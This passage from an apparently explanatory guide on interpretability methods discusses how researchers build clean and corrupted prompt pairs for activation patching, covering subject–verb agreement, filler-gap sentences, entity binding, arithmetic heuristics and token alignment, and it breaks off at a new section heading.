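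Other features look more like special cases. One affects the output only when the start year is 11, and favours years around 11. Another is active for start years from 6 to 14 and favours years from roughly 10 to 30. Hanna and colleagues had said their circuit might work as a lookup table, and these features fit that idea. But Goodfire had selected them with a prompt about 1711. Goodfire suggests that other start years would activate similar features of their own, and that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

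Goodfire also found a feature that favours small numbers when the start year is below 27, and describes it as seemingly incorrect for the task. The feature may instead contribute to the preference for nearby years, since an event that began in 1711 is more likely to end in 1720 than in 1790.

A third kind of feature has no clear counterpart in the original circuit. One such feature favours even years after an odd start year, and was among the strongest influences on the answer "20". Another favours multiples of five. The original experiment was unlikely to detect the even-year feature because when the clean year is odd, so is 01, and a feature that responds only to whether a number is odd or even will have the same output in both runs. Its effect would also not show up well in either score, since the probability difference adds up odd and even years together, and the cutoff sharpness compares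 YY+1 with YY−1, which are always both odd or both even.

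## Subject–verb agreement: minimal pairs from psycholinguistics

Hanna and colleagues wrote the greater-than prompts and their 01 corruption for their own study, but researchers looking for circuits behind a model's grammar can start from existing sentences. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long built experiments around closely matched pairs of sentences. Many of these pairs test whether a verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "The key is" and "The keys are".

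### What a minimal pair controls for

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one controlled feature. Suppose people read "The key to the cabinets are" more slowly than "The key to the cabinets is". Both sentences have the same nouns, length and topic, so the number of the verb is the likely cause of the delay.

Such pairs also suit activation patching, which detects only what differs between two prompts. Both prompts can be real sentences, whereas causal tracing adds noise to the embeddings of one prompt. The wrong answer is also easier to choose. If the correct verb is "is", the obvious wrong answer is "are", but someone studying how a model recalls the Colosseum's location has to decide whether to compare "Rome" with "Paris" or with some other city.

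The existing test sets need some adapting first. BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs) pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. A program generated the pairs from grammars that linguists had written. SyntaxGym consists of test suites, each for one grammatical feature. An item in its agreement suite has four versions:

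- The author near the senators is good.
- The author near the senators are good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator is good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator are good.

The model passes if it finds "is" more probable than "are" after "author", and "are" more probable than "is" after "authors".

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts SyntaxGym for patching and has 29 tasks, 28 of them from SyntaxGym. The researchers chose SyntaxGym over BLiMP, which has many more examples, because they needed two grammatical sentences that call for different continuations. They kept the grammatical versions of each item and held the second noun constant, which gives pairs such as "The author near the senators" (is) and "The authors near the senators" (are). Each suite had fewer than 50 items, so they treated the parts of a sentence as slots, filled them with parts from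 different items, and removed by hand any options that sounded doubtful. The model's inputs are therefore templated again, though linguists designed the contrast.

### Three pairs from one sentence

In "The key to the cabinets", the second noun differs in number from the subject. Psycholinguists call such a noun an attractor, because it can cause the verb to agree with it instead of the subject. Changing the number of the subject, the attractor or the verb gives three different minimal pairs.

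| What changes | The two prompts | Right verb | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The key to the cabinets / The keys to the cabinets | is / are | Components that carry the subject's number to the verb |
| Intervening noun | The key to the cabinets / The key to the cabinet | is / is | Components through which the other noun affects the verb |
| Verb | The key to the cabinets is / The key to the cabinets are | Already in the prompt | What the model does from the verb onwards |

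Most circuit studies change the number of the subject, for example from "the key to the cabinets" to "the keys to the cabinets." The last noun stays the same, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the same verb form for both prompts and get one wrong. Changing the subject also changes whether the two nouns match in number, but a prompt set with equal numbers of singular and plural second nouns averages this out.

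Changing the intervening noun doesn't change the right answer, so if the model handles both prompts well, patching has almost no difference in output to restore. The pair is useful when the model makes mistakes. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that Pythia-1B got 94.8% of their agreement pairs right at the end of training, and that its errors occurred where the intervening noun had the opposite number from the subject. Changing the subject would not show how that noun interferes.

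Changing only the verb gives a BLiMP pair. The two sentences are identical before the verb, so patching activations there has no effect. The pair can therefore show that the model prefers "is", but not how it computes that preference. The two verbs still serve as the right and wrong answers in the logit difference for the other pairs.

### From gender to number

The use of paired sentences to patch language models goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). The paper borrowed a statistical method that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. In the standard example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the prompt as the drug and a component of the model as the aspirin.

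Their subject was gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured

y = p(he) / p(she).

In the worked example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so their ratio y was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised y to 13.1, a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. A component's indirect effect is the change in y when the prompt keeps "nurse" and only that component's activation is patched in from the "man" prompt.

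Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 professions, leaving out any profession that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. To study attention, they used different prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and replaced "she" with "he". In GPT-2 small, patching ten attention heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

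Replacing "she" with "he" changes little besides gender, but replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the profession. With the profession prompts, the neurons with the strongest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, and some of them may respond to the loss of the word "nurse" rather than to the change in gender. In another experiment, Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". That answer is ambiguous, because "they" in "The accountant said that they" may refer to a group of other people.

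Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to agreement, where the change to the prompt can be smaller. They switched the subject noun between singular and plural in 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, and patched individual neurons. The effects in GPT-2 followed two patterns.

| Structure | Example | Effect of the top neurons, by layer |
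|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | Rises towards the last layers |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | Rises towards the last layers |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | Peaks in the first and upper-middle layers, then falls to zero |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | Same |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | Same |
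| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | Same |

Putting a single word between the subject and verb was enough to produce the other pattern. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. A study limited to sentences like "The athlete confuses" would have found only that mechanism.

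The layers alone do not show whether there are two mechanisms. If Finlayson and colleagues patched neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues did at the profession, the position of the verb could explain much of the difference. When the verb comes next, the model predicts it from the subject's position, so even neurons in the last layers can affect it directly. When another word intervenes, attention first has to move the subject's grammatical number to a later position, and after that layer neurons at the subject no longer affect the prediction. One mechanism that adds this step only when a word intervenes would produce the same two curves.

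Finlayson and colleagues also compared structures by the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, the overlap between structures resembled a linguist's idea of which structures are alike, but the researchers chose that layer because it fit best.

### A head that carries the subject's number

Finlayson and colleagues got no consistent results for attention heads, whereas more recent studies have found that one or a few heads are mostly responsible for agreement. A likely reason is that Finlayson and colleagues used Vig and colleagues' method, which replaces a head's attention weights. These weights determine which positions the head reads from. The subject is in the same position in "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", so a head may attend to it equally in both runs. The information at that position differs, but only patching the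 head's output transfers it.

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) patched head outputs in Google's Gemma 2B. They used English pairs from CausalGym in which a relative clause follows the subject. Head 13.7 had the largest effect. Its output varied along a single direction depending on whether the subject was singular or plural. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responded to that direction, making "are" and "were" more likely for plural subjects and "is" and "has" more likely for singular ones.

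Ferrando and Costa-jussà built similar pairs in Spanish and found the same head. When they added the English number direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences, the model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The direction therefore can't be tied to English words. But when the neuron favours "is" and "has", it also favours the plural verbs "continúan" in Spanish and "sembrano" in Italian. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's pairs use only forms of "to be" and "to have", so these exceptions would not affect their scores.

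Yao and colleagues looked for the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B with 400 pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They reduced it to 18 neurons and one attention head, also numbered 13.7 by coincidence. They measured sufficiency by patching in the whole circuit's activations from the partner sentence and calculating how far the logit difference moved towards the partner's value. The logit difference was 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners, and patching moved it to −2.29, so sufficiency was 83%. Necessity is the share of the logit difference that disappears when they mean-ablate the circuit.

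They then tested the circuit on other sentences, including 80 from Wikipedia text for which they wrote the partner sentences by hand.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, subject type ("that loved the …") | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, object type ("that the … loved") | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
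| Wikipedia text | 73% | 82% |

This is good evidence that the circuit does not depend on one template. But the circuit failed when the prompt ended in an adverb. One possible explanation is that the adverb changes the inputs to eight of the circuit's neurons, which act at the last position. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the circuit is complete, and another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number.

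The circuit changed during training even though the prompts stayed the same. At step 2,000 the model already got 99% of the pairs right, but two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's grammatical number. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had taken over that role. Some differences between published circuits will come from the models rather than the prompts.

### Filler-gap sentences

Another well-studied family of minimal pairs uses sentences where a word appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", and the place after the verb stays empty. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. Replacing "who" with "that" removes the filler, so "liked" then needs an object after it, as in "I know that the man liked him". A model that follows the rule should continue "I know who the man liked" with a full stop and "I know that the man liked"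 with "him".

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, wrote pairs for seven constructions of this kind, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". They used distributed alignment search, which learns one direction in the model's activations and swaps only the part along it. If b and s are the activations on the two sentences and a is the learned direction, the new activation is

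b + (s·a − b·a)a.

Since training rewards any direction that produces the desired answer, success on similar pairs proves little. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues kept the sentences but replaced the answers with arbitrary words, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". The method still did well, although there is no reason for the model to link those words to grammar. On Pythia-6.9B, its average effect on the original answers was a log odds ratio of 9.95, against 3.42 for a simpler linear classifier. Subtracting the scores on arbitrary answers reversed the order, with 2.48 for the method and 3.79 for the classifier.

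Boguraev and colleagues therefore tested whether a direction learned on some constructions also works on others. It did, and it worked much better there than on two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement, where the related words are similarly far apart but there is no gap. The other compared transitive and intransitive verbs, where the expected continuations are also "him" or a full stop. A direction that only made a full stop more likely should have transferred to this second control.

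However, transfer was weaker between sentences about people and sentences about things, even within one construction. These sentences use different fillers, "who" and "what", which the standard grammatical account treats alike. The pairs thus located something partly general and partly specific to the filler. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of people, whose grammar has exceptions and whose behaviour varies.

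*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) objects that neither this study nor CausalGym sufficiently tested learned directions on sentences unlike those used in training. The objection is stronger against CausalGym, which trains and tests on the same kind of sentence. Boguraev and colleagues did test on held-out constructions, but all their sentences came from templates with a common structure.

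### More than one change

A pair is minimal only if the intended feature changes by itself, and grammar often prevents this. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adapts BLiMP sentences into the pair "These students who loved the Borgias" and "This student who loved the Borgias". The determiner has to change with the noun, since "These student" is ungrammatical. The model could then choose the verb from "These" alone, in which case patching only at the noun would understate how much the subject's number matters. With "The", which is the same in the singular and plural, only the noun changes. In Spanish, ordinary articles change too, so "el" becomes "los" in the plural.

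Filler-gap pairs have similar problems. Boguraev and colleagues pair the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked" with a sentence that begins "It was clear that the man liked", which replaces a noun phrase with an adjective and also changes the meaning. Testing on other constructions helps, because a component that responds only to the difference between "the boy" and "clear" should have no effect on a pair that contrasts "who" with "that".

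### Generated sentences and selected words

Finlayson and colleagues generated their prompts by combining nouns and verbs at random, to reduce a different confound. If a sentence comes from a corpus, the model may have seen its words together in training and could choose the verb by familiarity. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) goes further by replacing the subject with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs", and varies the number of attractors from none to three.

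The drawback of templates is that the sentences are odd and repeat the same vocabulary. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that templated sentences differ systematically from natural ones, but say that natural text is hard to use because the pairs must match. The Wikipedia test by Yao and colleagues shows that natural text can be used on a small scale, with partner sentences written by hand.

Tokenisation narrows the vocabulary further. Ferrando and Costa-jussà kept only single-token words, as did Yao and colleagues, so that the two prompts line up. This also removes an obvious cue, because a plural "s" with its own token would mark number without the model having to know the noun. But single-token words tend to be common, and a circuit found on them may not handle rare nouns the same way.

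Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, gave up naturalness for control more openly. They compared agreement in 29 languages using translations of one prompt, "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and changed the pronoun. They kept only verbs whose two forms differ just in the last token, and prompts that the model answered correctly. When the tokenizer splits a verb, the model therefore only has to supply the ending, which is closer to filling in a grammar table than to writing a sentence.

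The shared template could make the languages look alike even if their grammar worked differently inside the model. Gidi and colleagues partly address this by including Chinese and three other languages that show no agreement in the tested forms. With the same template, the important heads in these four were much less like those in the remaining languages. English was closest to the inflecting languages in the third person singular, where its verbs change. The inflecting languages were also more alike when the score was the contrast between the right and wrong verb forms than when it was the logit of the right form alone. That logit also rewards heads that make the verb more likely for reasons unrelated to agreement.

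### Grammar or a surface cue?

A subject pair shows which components respond to the subject's number, but in English the subject is usually also the first noun. A model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would get every answer right on Yao and colleagues' templates. The Wikipedia sentences are a better test, since real sentences can have another noun before the subject.

Finlayson and colleagues' structures can separate the two accounts if researchers use them together. Agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong verb in "The mother behind the cars approves", and agreeing with the first noun gives the wrong verb in "The friend that the lawyers like". A component that carries the right number in both kinds of sentence follows neither shortcut. Good results on only one structure cannot rule out both shortcuts, even if researchers test many nouns and verbs.

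Even a good subject pair can't show how the model works out which noun is the subject, because the subject is in the same position in both prompts. A pair that changes which noun the verb must agree with could show this. For example, "The friend that the lawyers" should be followed by "like", and "The friend of the lawyers" should be followed by "likes". The prompts differ only in the word "that" or "of", which determines which noun the verb agrees with.

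## Entity binding: prompts built around a guessed algorithm

Most of the agreement sentences could not show whether a model finds the subject or just uses the first noun. The same difficulty arises in entity binding, the linking of things mentioned together in a text, such as an object and the box it is in, so that the model can later answer a question about them. Several algorithms could do this, and early studies tested mainly one of them.

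### When a test is circular

Suppose a hypothesis H predicts the model's output on every prompt in a set, and a rival R predicts exactly the same outputs. The results are then equally probable under both,

P(results | H) = P(results | R),

and they can't favour H, however many prompts there are and however often the model gives the predicted answer. Anyone who counts this success as evidence for H is assuming the conclusion. In a patching experiment, the predictions concern the output after a patch, so H and R must predict different outputs for at least some pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.

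The IOI templates were circular in this sense if we look only at outputs, because "drop the repeated name" and several other rules all give "Mary". Wang and colleagues needed altered sentences to separate the token signal from the position signal.

Choosing a question, which every experiment requires, is different and does no harm. Someone who studies only sentences about boxes can make claims only about boxes, but this limit doesn't determine the result in advance.

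### One sentence, several algorithms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, illustrate entity binding with the list "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", followed by "Box D contains the". The next word should be "key". A model could get there in at least three ways:

- It could work out that box D is in the first clause and output the object from the first clause.
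- It could search for the earlier "D" and output the object that goes with it.
- It could store a pointer to "key" at the first "D" while reading the list. The later "D" would pick up the pointer, and the model would follow it back to "key".

Asking about box C instead doesn't help, because all three then give "rose". Changing the question does rule out cruder shortcuts. *Legible Failures* (2026) keeps a list fixed and asks about each of its K items in turn, to check a probe (a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's activations). A probe that picked up only the most recent item would be right 1/K of the time, and the probe did better than that on 15 of 16 models. But a probe that read the item's position and one that read its name would both pass. Any algorithm that solves the task answers every question correctly, so correct answers alone can't distinguish between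 such algorithms.

### The positional account

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used contexts with two pairs, such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", followed by a question about where one of them lives. They proposed that the model attaches one tag, or "binding ID", to Alice and France and another to Bob and Thailand, then answers by finding the country whose tag matches the name in the question.

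To test this in LLaMA-30B, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging activations over 500 samples, then used it to swap the two countries' tags. Accuracy on the original question fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, since the model now linked Alice to Thailand. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect, and swapping both sets cancelled out, restoring accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The answers hardly changed when they altered the model's positional information so that the activations for Alice and Bob appeared to have traded places in the text.

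The tags therefore don't depend on where a word currently sits in the text. They could still record the order in which the pairs appeared, because with two pairs the tags are equivalent to "first" and "second". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) interpreted them this way, based on a small subspace of the activations that mainly encodes order and determines which attribute the model links to which entity.

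Feng and Steinhardt also found a task on which their binding-ID account failed. They gave an instruction-tuned model, Tulu-13B, a list of answer options before a movie review. One version listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", and the other listed "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". "Negative" and "Positive" are in the same places in both lists, so their binding IDs should be the same, and patching the activations at the end of these words from one version into the other should change nothing. Instead, the patch almost completely switched the model's answers. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the model links each option directly to its letter in this task. The two prompts could show this because the two accounts predict different results when patching between them.

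Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied box sentences with seven boxes. They put the object before the label ("The apple is in box F") so that the list and the final "Box F contains the" would differ in structure, and the model could not just copy the longest matching stretch of text. Using path patching in Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66%.

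To find out what the heads carry, Prakash and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt pair, for the object, the label and the position. In the position pair, they patched into a prompt that listed a document in box X, a pot in box Y and a cross in box Z, followed by a question about box X. The activations came from a prompt that listed three other objects in boxes A, B and C, followed by a question about box C. Patching heads that carry the position of the answer should make the model output "cross", the third object in the first list. In two of the circuit's four groups of heads, about 70% of the heads fitted this description, and they concluded that the model mainly uses position.

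The label pair could have given the opposite result, so this test wasn't circular. But the rival accounts could not have produced an answer in the position pair, because neither Box C nor the object it contained is in the list that the model is reading, and a label or a pointer to an object would match nothing there. The pair shows that the heads carry information about position, but not whether the model would still rely on position if it could also use the label. Also, when Prakash and colleagues varied the wording of the position pairs, patching gave the predicted object only 16% to 38% of the time, where chance is 14%.

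Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found stronger support for order in stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink. In one run, the right answer was "coffee". They patched in activations from a story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, where the answer was "tea". With activations from layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B, the output became "beer", the other drink in the original story. From layer 56 onwards, the output was "tea". So the middle layers at the end of the prompt carry a pointer to a place in the order, and the later layers carry the drink itself. However, stories with only two characters can't test how the model handles places in the middle of the order.

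### A pair on which the rivals disagree

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, name the three algorithms the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. They designed prompt pairs for which each of the three predicts a different answer after patching. The following pair applies their design to the box sentences:

- Original: "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C, the cup is in box F, the map is in box B. Box B contains the"
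- Counterfactual: "The key is in box F, the cup is in box D, the rose is in box C, the map is in box B. Box D contains the"

The right answer is "map" for the original and "cup" for the counterfactual. The experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual, saves the residual stream at the last token, and puts it into the run on the original at the same layer.

| Mechanism | What the saved activation carries | Answer after patching |
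|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second in the list" | rose |
| Lexical | "Box D" | key |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "cup" | cup |
| None of these | Nothing that affects the answer | map |

The list needs at least four boxes for each row to have its own answer. With only the key and the rose, a single prompt pair could not distinguish the three mechanisms.

"Cup" is also the answer to the counterfactual, so the patch might have carried the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues resolved this by using counterfactual answers that do not appear in the original prompt. In the box example, "coin" would replace "cup" in the counterfactual. A pointer to "coin" would match nothing in the original list, but a finished answer would make the model say "coin". The model did not give the absent word when they patched at the last layer before it retrieves the answer, but it did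 when they patched one layer later, so the earlier activation carries a pointer.

### A mixture that shifts with position

In their main experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B lists of 20 groups. When the saved activation pointed to the first or last group, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others matched none of the three predictions, but most of these were close to the position the positional mechanism predicted. The mechanism seems to specify only an approximate position in the list.

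The lexical and reflexive mechanisms have sharper effects, and which one matters more depends on word order. If the answer comes last in its group, as in "Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?", the model mainly uses the lexical mechanism. If it comes first, as in "Who loves pie?", the model uses the reflexive one. Attention cannot read later tokens, so the activation at "Ann" contains nothing about "pie", and the model cannot find Ann by searching for a name labelled with "pie". The box sentences also put the answer first, with the object before the label. Prakash and colleagues chose this order to prevent copying, and it probably also reduced the role of the lexical mechanism.

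The pattern held in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. On shorter lists, the positional mechanism explained more of the answers in the middle of the list, consistent with its success in studies of two or three groups. Adding filler sentences to the short lists changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used the same kind of pairs with up to eight objects and found that models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while models trained on images retrieved entities by content. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one position in the list can explain another position poorly.

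Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. If the patched activation points to group P by position, to group L by the queried word and to group R by the pointer, the score of the entity in group i is

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ(P)²) + w_lex(L) · [i = L] + w_ref(R) · [i = R],

where N is a bell curve centred on P, its width σ(P) is a quadratic function of P, and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term thus spreads over neighbouring groups, while the other two each raise a single entity. They ran 150 patches for every combination of P, L and R, averaged the model's output probabilities for each combination, and fitted the weights to 70% of the averages.

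The table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched averages like these for Gemma on sentences about musicians. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

| Version | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
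| Position alone, spread over neighbours | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the gap between the average of 0.95 for the full formula and 0.44 for exact position, which is worse than a uniform guess. The comparison is a little unfair to the older account, because a version that puts all its probability on one group is penalised heavily for near misses. Position with a spread does much better, though still clearly worse than the mixture. The 0.95 describes average distributions over the entities in the list, not the share of individual prompts on which the formula predicts the model's answer.

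The weights come from patched runs in which the three mechanisms point to different groups, whereas in ordinary text they point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the entity they both pointed to. The weights therefore show which mechanism determines the answer when the three conflict, but a mechanism that is overridden in those runs may still contribute when all three agree.

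### Writing the hypothesis as a causal model

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and Prakash and colleagues in their study of beliefs, call their patches interchange interventions. An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the experimenter predicts in advance what answer the patch should produce. The prediction comes from causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in 2021. The hypothesis is written as a small program with named variables, and each variable corresponds to some activation in the network. The test of the positional account of the box pair works as follows.

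1. Write the program: find the queried box, set P to its place in the list, and output the object at place P.
2. Run the program on the counterfactual, which gives P = 2.
3. Run the program on the original, but set P to 2. It outputs "rose".
4. Patch the corresponding activation from the counterfactual into the language model's run on the original, and check whether the model also outputs "rose".

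Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of prompt pairs on which the program and the model agree in step 4. If it is high, the program is a good abstraction of the model, at least for those pairs.

This makes the hypothesis explicit enough to be refuted, but the score still depends on the inputs. If P and a rival variable L lead to the same output on every pair, both programs get the same accuracy. The score also depends on which groups the questions ask about. Suppose the positional program were right on every pair about the first and last groups and on 20% of pairs about the other 18. Its accuracy would be 28% if the pairs covered all 20 groups equally, and 100% if they covered only the first and last.

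*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore sorts the inputs by how well a program explains them, instead of reporting one average. For the positional program in Gemma 2 2B, the well-explained inputs are mostly questions about the start or end of the list, and the poorly explained ones are mostly about the middle. Classifiers trained on the model's internal features predicted which new inputs would be well explained, and outperformed classifiers that used hand-labelled features.

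Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead uses replacements that should roughly preserve the model's performance if the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis states which property of the input each activation depends on, and the experimenter replaces each activation with one from a randomly chosen input that shares this property. For the positional account, the activation at the end of a prompt about the second box could be replaced with one from any other prompt about a second box.

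The inputs matter here because they determine what the random replacement varies. If every list began with box D followed by box C, all prompts about the second box would also be about box C. The replacement would then preserve the label along with the position, and the positional hypothesis would pass even if the model used only labels. Shuffling the labels would expose the error. A very detailed hypothesis can also pass too easily. Under the hypothesis that every activation depends on the entire input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so nothing changes.

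Researchers have to think of the rival explanations themselves before they can use any of these methods to test them. The positional and lexical accounts were obvious candidates, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to think of the reflexive one before they could design prompt pairs to detect it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still uses contexts with two bound pairs to test for binding IDs. It estimates each ID by averaging activations over prompts about the first or the second entity, then tests the result on new entities. This rules out an explanation based on particular words, but it can't distinguish an abstract tag from a record of which pair came first.

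### Arithmetic: many heuristics instead of one algorithm

People learn a single algorithm for addition at school (add the units, carry if necessary, then add the tens), so it is natural to expect one in a language model too. Circuit studies usually restrict the prompts to numbers that the tokenizer keeps whole. Rai and colleagues, following earlier work, use sums such as "10 + 50 =" in which both operands and the result are single tokens. This keeps the positions aligned and lets the experimenter score one output token.

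In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that the circuit for such sums uses a sparse set of neurons rather than the school method. Each neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and raises the logits of answers that fit it. No single neuron computes the sum. The correct answer gets a high score because many of these heuristics raise its logit at once, and together they account for most of the model's accuracy.

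Correct answers could not have revealed this, because a model using the school algorithm would produce them too. The choice of sums can also hide differences between algorithms. For example, a method that adds each column but never carries gets "10 + 50" right, because that sum needs no carry, but it answers 32 instead of 42 for "17 + 25".

The restriction to single tokens also limits the finding. A model that writes a long sum one token at a time has to produce the leading digits before it has written the digits that determine the carry. It may need a different method for this, and the heuristics found on short sums are not evidence for or against that.

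## Prompts of unequal length: the need to match token positions

Circuit researchers restrict many tasks, including arithmetic, to words or numbers that the tokenizer keeps as single tokens, because activation patching works position by position. A patch might copy the activation at the tenth token of one run into the tenth token of another. The result makes sense only if the tenth token plays the same role in both prompts, a requirement called token alignment.

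### One extra token

If a researcher replaces "Mary" with "Siobhan" in the IOI sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the tokenizer splits the new name into "Si" and "obhan", and every token after the name moves one position to the right.

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Mary | and | John | went | John | to | (none) |
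| Corrupted prompt | Si | obhan | and | John | , | drink | to |

Both sentences repeat "John", so a head that detects the repetition should behave the same way in both runs. But position 10, the second "John" in the clean prompt, is a comma in the corrupted one. Noising a duplicate token head there replaces its signal about the repeated name with whatever it computes at a comma, and the logit difference will probably fall. The researcher would conclude that the head responds to the change from Mary to Siobhan, although only the shift in token positions caused the drop. At position 14, the patch would bring in activations from "drink", where the model is not predicting a name.

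Counting positions from the end of the sentence lines up everything after the name, but "Mary" then corresponds to two tokens in the other prompt. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so activations at shifted positions differ a little even where the words match.

Alignment also matters across the prompt set. A mean activation or average attribution score for position 10 is meaningful only if position 10 has the same role in every prompt.

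### What alignment excludes

The usual solution is to write prompts whose token positions already match. Wang and colleagues used single-token names in fixed templates, Hanna and colleagues left out years that GPT-2 encodes as one token, and Zhang and Nanda paired only subjects with equal numbers of tokens.

The same constraint applies in recent studies of larger models. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) examines in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Gemma-2 2B might see Moldova paired with Chisinau, Georgia with Tbilisi and Tanzania with Dodoma, and then have to complete "Germany". Names can have several tokens, but each replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original. In the fully corrupted version of this prompt, "Moldova" and "Chisinau" become "misreference" and "nothosaurus".

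A narrower corruption is meant to pair countries with other countries' capitals. In the printed example, Zagreb replaces Tbilisi, but Chisinau and Dodoma are still paired with their own countries. If that happened because few capitals have the right number of tokens, the requirement to match token lengths made the corruption weaker than intended.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the attention heads behind multi-step deduction in four models with up to about 14 billion parameters. Their prompts list facts and rules such as "If K then U", with single capital letters as premises, followed by a chain of reasoning in a fixed notation. The data-generating program makes a clean prompt, corrupts it, and keeps the pair only if both prompts have identical structure. It tries up to ten times as many pairs as it needs.

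In one corruption, Nguyen and colleagues change the search strategy in the worked examples, for instance from breadth-first to depth-first, to find the heads that pick up the strategy. The corrupted chain must be as long as the clean one, so this excludes problems that one strategy solves in fewer steps, where the choice of strategy arguably matters most. They acknowledge that their results may not generalise to free-form reasoning.

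Requiring token positions to match rules out a lot of ordinary language. Names that the tokenizer splits must be left out, or swapped only for names that split into the same number of tokens. Most paraphrases are also excluded, since "Mary got a drink from John" puts the two names in different positions from "John gave a drink to Mary". One extra adjective is enough to misalign a pair, and translating a prompt almost always misaligns it.

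A template can also fail on a new model because its tokenizer is different. Llama-3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a single digit, so "17" followed by another two-digit token presumably never appeared in its training data. On the greater-than prompts it generated whitespace and got 0% right, while GPT-2 small got 100%.

### Adding up scores over positions

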